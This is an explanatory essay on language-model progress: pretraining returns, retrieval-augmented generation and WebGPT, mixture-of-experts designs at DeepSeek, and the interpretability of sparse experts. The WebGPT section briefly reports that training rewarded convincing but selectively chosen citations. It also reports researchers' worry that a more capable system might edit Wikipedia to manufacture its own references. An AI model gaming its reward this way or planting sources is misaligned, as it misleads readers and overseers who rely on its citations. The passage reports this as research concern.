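By 2025 Toews believed that pretraining was giving smaller returns. In May of that year he told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that it had become increasingly clear during 2024 that the scaling laws for pretraining "really were plateauing". He called the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, very powerful, but thought it was still unclear whether they would allow many more years of improvement. He suspected that the underlying abilities of models were growing more slowly than they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He didn't think this mattered much for business, since companies could create trillions of dollars of value with existing models.

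Under Hoffmann's formula, every tenfold increase in text and parameters lowers the loss by less than the one before, so smaller returns don't show that the scaling laws have stopped working. Smaller returns could also have causes other than a lack of text. Very large models are expensive to run for customers, so a company might stop making them bigger while it still had text to spare.

On the same show, Toews was cautious about synthetic data for robots. He pointed out that there is no equivalent of the internet for robot movements, and that too little data limits how large a useful model can be. Some experts hope to fill the gap with simulation. Toews leaned toward those who consider real-world data essential because simulators miss too much detail. Still, he expected simulators to improve and developers to end up combining simulated and real data, as they do for self-driving cars.

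Morcos was more optimistic about pretraining. In his post on BeyondWeb, he described the obstacles to good synthetic data as "surmountable", which implies that developers can overcome the shortage of web text. That September, he and Toews discussed in Unsupervised Learning's *AI Round Up* (2025) whether progress was slowing or had moved to new methods such as reinforcement learning. Two months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a position close to Toews's. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow.

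Toews may well have been right about pretraining in May 2025, but the doubts he expressed then about reasoning models now look too cautious. When he and Morcos returned to the podcast in June 2026, coding agents could work on long tasks and engineers were becoming managers of agents, according to Redpoint Ventures. The conversation closed with the prediction that self-improving AI systems were closer than they had been six months earlier, though not as close as the most dramatic forecasts suggested. By then the two men were discussing a shortage of computing power instead of data. Morcos thought it might become so severe that laboratories would stop selling access to their models through APIs altogether.

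## Can retrieval and sparse models make language models more reliable and cheaper?

In his February 2023 column, Toews also predicted that language models would look up outside information, which should make their answers more reliable, and use only part of their network at a time, which should make them cheaper. Researchers had already built working versions of both kinds of model.

### Why models make things up

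A model that answers from its parameters alone has nothing to check its answer against. It learns facts only as a side effect of learning to predict tokens, and stores them across billions of parameters. Asked about an obscure chemist, it can write a fluent biography with the wrong date of birth. Its parameters also stop changing when training ends, so it goes on listing politicians as in office after they have left. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) also wrote in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* that such a model offers little insight into where its answers come from.

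Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) point out in *WebGPT* that a model can also give false answers because it has learned its training text well, including the popular mistakes in it. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you get seven years of bad luck. More training on the same text wouldn't fix this, because people write the same thing about broken mirrors.

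### Looking it up

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), which the researchers stored in an index. A second network turns each incoming question x into a list of the same length, q(x). The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score to passages that are likely to help:

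P(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The software then fetches the best few passages, usually five or ten, and joins each to the question. A language model called BART writes the answer from the combined text. The probability of an answer y is a sum over the retrieved passages:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

P(z | x) is the weight of a passage, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that BART writes y given the question and that passage. The sum is approximate because it leaves out the millions of passages with low scores. Suppose the question is who leads a country, and the software finds two passages. A report on the last election has a weight of 0.8, and BART gives the right name a probability of 0.9 when it uses that report. A passage on the national football team has a weight of 0.2, and BART gives the right name a probability of 0.1 when it uses that passage. The total probability of the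 right name is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The researchers took the passage and question networks from an earlier system, which had been trained on labeled passages for two standard sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They added no more passage labels. They then trained the question network and BART together to make correct answers more probable, but kept the passage index fixed because rebuilding it would have taken a lot of computation.

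On Natural Questions, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and BART had only 400 million. Retrieval therefore compensated for a large difference in size, but more than half of the system's answers still didn't match. When people compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, they judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART alone in 7.1%.

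The researchers also tested whether they could update the system without retraining it. They asked it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the Wikipedia and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents therefore changed most of the answers. This helps keep a model current, but it also means that a wrong document will probably produce a wrong answer.

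### Answers with references

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the fixed index with the live web. Their system, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that issued text commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 such actions, it wrote an answer with references to the passages it had quoted. The researchers first trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons of pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

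People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it correctly said you might cut yourself. But because it sometimes quoted unreliable pages, it also said that wishes can come true by the power of thought.

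References made the answers easier to check, since a reader can compare a claim with a passage much faster than they can research it from scratch. However, the training rewarded references that people found convincing, even if they were not a fair selection of the evidence. The researchers also worried that citations would make wrong answers look more authoritative, and considered whether a more capable system might edit Wikipedia to create a reference for itself. WebGPT could not do this directly, as it could only search and follow existing links.

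Later systems still have this problem. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites RAGTruth, a collection of hallucinations compiled to help developers make retrieval-based models more trustworthy. Retrieval can fail because the software finds the wrong passage, the passage is false, or the model misreports it. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining hallucinations were mostly errors in paraphrase and synthesis, which a better search engine would not correct.

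### Did search change in 2023?

In December 2022, Toews predicted that search would change more in 2023 than at any time since Google became popular in the early 2000s. A year later, he marked this prediction "Correct". He wrote that many millions of people now went to ChatGPT instead of Google to find information. Google's chatbot, Bard, had well over 100 million users, Microsoft had launched a similar product, and the startups Perplexity and You.com were growing fast. Revenue was also growing fast at Glean and Hebbia, which help companies search their internal documents.

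This is better evidence than he gave for the prediction about training data, though it doesn't compare 2023 with other years, such as those in which search moved to phones, or show whether people used Google less. He still seems to have been right about the direction. In 2022, Richard Socher of You.com told Toews that summarization was "incredibly hard" because there was little good training data for it (Radical Ventures' *NLP's hardest problems*). By the end of 2023, several companies offered chatbots that summarized what they found on the web.

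But the search prediction is only partial evidence for the forecast about retrieval. Toews described the new kind of search as a conversation with a model "trained on the entire internet", and a model can hold such a conversation without looking anything up, as the first ChatGPT did. Searching a company's files is a clearer case, because a model can't have learned the contents of documents that weren't in its pretraining data.

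### Retrieval, long inputs or retraining

Developers can also give a model new information by putting whole documents into its input, which has become more practical as input limits have grown. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek extended its model's limit from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the model could find a planted fact at any length up to that limit. This may be the better method for a contract or a small program, since retrieval can miss the relevant passage. In a fact-checking test by Lewis and colleagues, the top ten results included an article with the needed evidence 90% of the time.

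Even a long input can't hold a large collection of documents, though. The Wikipedia passages in that experiment come to 2.1 billion words, and a million-token input would hold less than 0.05% of them. The model also has to process the whole input, including the irrelevant parts. Researchers have proposed combining the methods, so that software selects a smaller set of documents and the model reads them in full.

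A third option is to train the new material into the model's parameters, and Yang's thesis on self-improving models showed one way to do this with small collections of documents. The model then doesn't have to search, which may suit knowledge that changes slowly, such as a medical specialty. It works poorly for election results, because each change needs more training and the answers come without a source. Retrieval still looks best for facts that change often or that a reader needs to check.

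### How a mixture of experts works

Retrieval adds work to every answer, while sparse models reduce it by leaving most of the network unused for any given token. The savings come from the feed-forward network, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. In larger models, feed-forward networks account for over two-thirds of the parameters and more than 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026).

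A mixture of experts replaces this network with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router computes a score hᵢ for every expert and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Only the experts with the highest weights process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

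Here x is the token's current representation and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If the router picks experts 3 and 7 with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 0.6 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₇(x), and the model doesn't run the other experts.

The router learns along with the experts, which can go wrong. An expert that gets more tokens early on also gets more training, so it improves and attracts still more tokens, while others hardly learn anything. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, so an uneven split also leaves some chips idle while others fall behind. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, added a penalty to the training loss:

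penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant, set to 0.01. With four experts, N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 1 if the split is even and 4 if every token goes to a single expert with full weight.

An overly strong penalty makes the model worse by pushing tokens toward experts that don't suit them. DeepSeek therefore relied mainly on a gentler correction. After each training step, its software slightly lowers a selection bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their outputs count.

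### Less computation, but just as much memory

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token:

37 / 671 ≈ 5.5%

Most of the model's layers have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which a router picks eight. Each token therefore uses nine of the 257 experts in such a layer, or 3.5%. The share of the whole model used is higher because attention and the first three layers run in full for every token.

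Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training DeepSeek's model, with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same total size would need 18 times as many because it would use all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. This figure excludes its earlier research and experiments.

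Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be ready. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, while its active parameters alone would need 74. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters, or 23 gigabytes, in each layer with experts. DeepSeek's smallest setup for producing answers uses 320 graphics chips, plus 32 for reading prompts. Moving tokens between chips also takes time, and during training it would have added about as much time as the computation if DeepSeek had not overlapped the two.

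Sparse models are therefore cheap per token for a company with enough users to keep hundreds of chips busy. Someone running one on a single computer benefits much less, because the whole model still has to fit in memory.

### From experiment to standard design

Early results were already strong when Toews wrote. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to only one expert and reported pretraining up to seven times as fast with the same computing resources. In one comparison, their model reached a set quality in 63 hours, while a larger dense model took 131 hours on the same hardware.

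*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion (8%) were active for each token. The model used about half as much computation per token as GPT-3 and about a third as much energy in training (456 megawatt-hours against 1,287). It also had a higher average score over 29 tasks, 62.7 against 56.9, when neither model was given examples. The two models differed in their training data and hardware, so not all of the gain came from sparsity.

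Du and colleagues wrote that sparse models were "not yet common" in language research. In *FineRMoE* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues called the mixture of experts the "prevailing architecture" of large language models. Toews picked a method that others had already shown to work but that was not yet widely used. Recent designs tend to use more and smaller experts, though Liao and colleagues note that performance declines once the experts become too small.

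### Are sparse models easier to interpret?

Many researchers have hoped that sparse models would also be easier to understand. In an ordinary network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to tell what the neuron does. If each expert handled one kind of material, people could inspect or remove it separately. But the name "expert" is misleading, because training divides the work among the experts in whatever way lowers the loss, rather than by assigned subject.

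Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed their model, *Monet*, to make this division clear. It builds the 262,144 experts in each layer by pairing 512 first parts with 512 second parts, so it doesn't have to store every expert separately. One expert responded to the names of US states, and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian" but not in "Bay Area".

The researchers tested whether such experts held separate knowledge by deleting those associated with one subject and measuring what the model could still do. Removing the Python experts lowered its Python score by 30.6 percentage points and its scores on five other programming languages by an average of 1.1. The effect was weaker for academic subjects. Removing the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7 points and the chemistry score by 2.4, so the model must have stored much of its knowledge of biology elsewhere.

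This clarity came with slightly lower accuracy, as the largest Monet model averaged 51.1% on a set of standard tests, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size. Monet also computes all the parts in a layer and gives the unwanted ones a weight of zero, so it saves much less computation than sparse models usually do. When Park and colleagues applied the same criterion to OLMoE, a standard sparse model, they found no experts that specialized in any of the 14 subjects.

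Earlier researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of specialty in a sparse model's experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that experts do small jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The best single neuron in an expert usually identified a concept better than the best one in a dense model, and the advantage grew as routing became sparser. The test picks the best neuron anywhere in the model, which could favor models with many experts to search. But OLMoE, a sparse model, also did better than a dense model with about as many total parameters, so sparsity seems to help.

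Researchers disagree about which part of a sparse model to interpret. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that single experts still mix concepts, and that the path a token takes through several layers is a clearer unit to study. In November 2026, *What MoE Routing Controls* described the interpretation of experts as still under debate. Sparse models appear somewhat easier to analyze than dense ones, but researchers are still far from being able to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

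### What might replace the transformer?

In September 2023, Toews argued that "no technology remains dominant forever" and asked what would come after the transformer. A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward network but keeps attention, so it doesn't answer his question. DeepSeek describes its model as a transformer, and Cetin and colleagues describe current language models as scaled-up transformers.

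The main reason to look for a successor to the transformer is that long texts take a lot of computing resources. While a transformer writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, so its memory use grows with every token. DeepSeek reduced this memory use without giving up attention. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers per token in each layer, about a 57th of the 32,768 that a standard design with the same dimensions would store.

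State-space layers avoid the growing store by keeping a fixed-size running summary, much as recurrent networks did, so they too can lose early details. Hybrid designs such as *OTCE* (2024) combine these layers with attention and experts, so the state-space layers do part of the transformer's work and attention does the rest.

The transformer also has the advantage of running well on existing hardware. Cetin and colleagues, including Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, trained models in which over 99% of the feed-forward activations were zero, with little loss of quality. In theory this removes most of the arithmetic, but on graphics chips, standard software for sparse calculations often runs slower than software for dense ones. With custom code, they gained about 20% in speed. A completely new design would probably lose some of its theoretical advantage in the same way.
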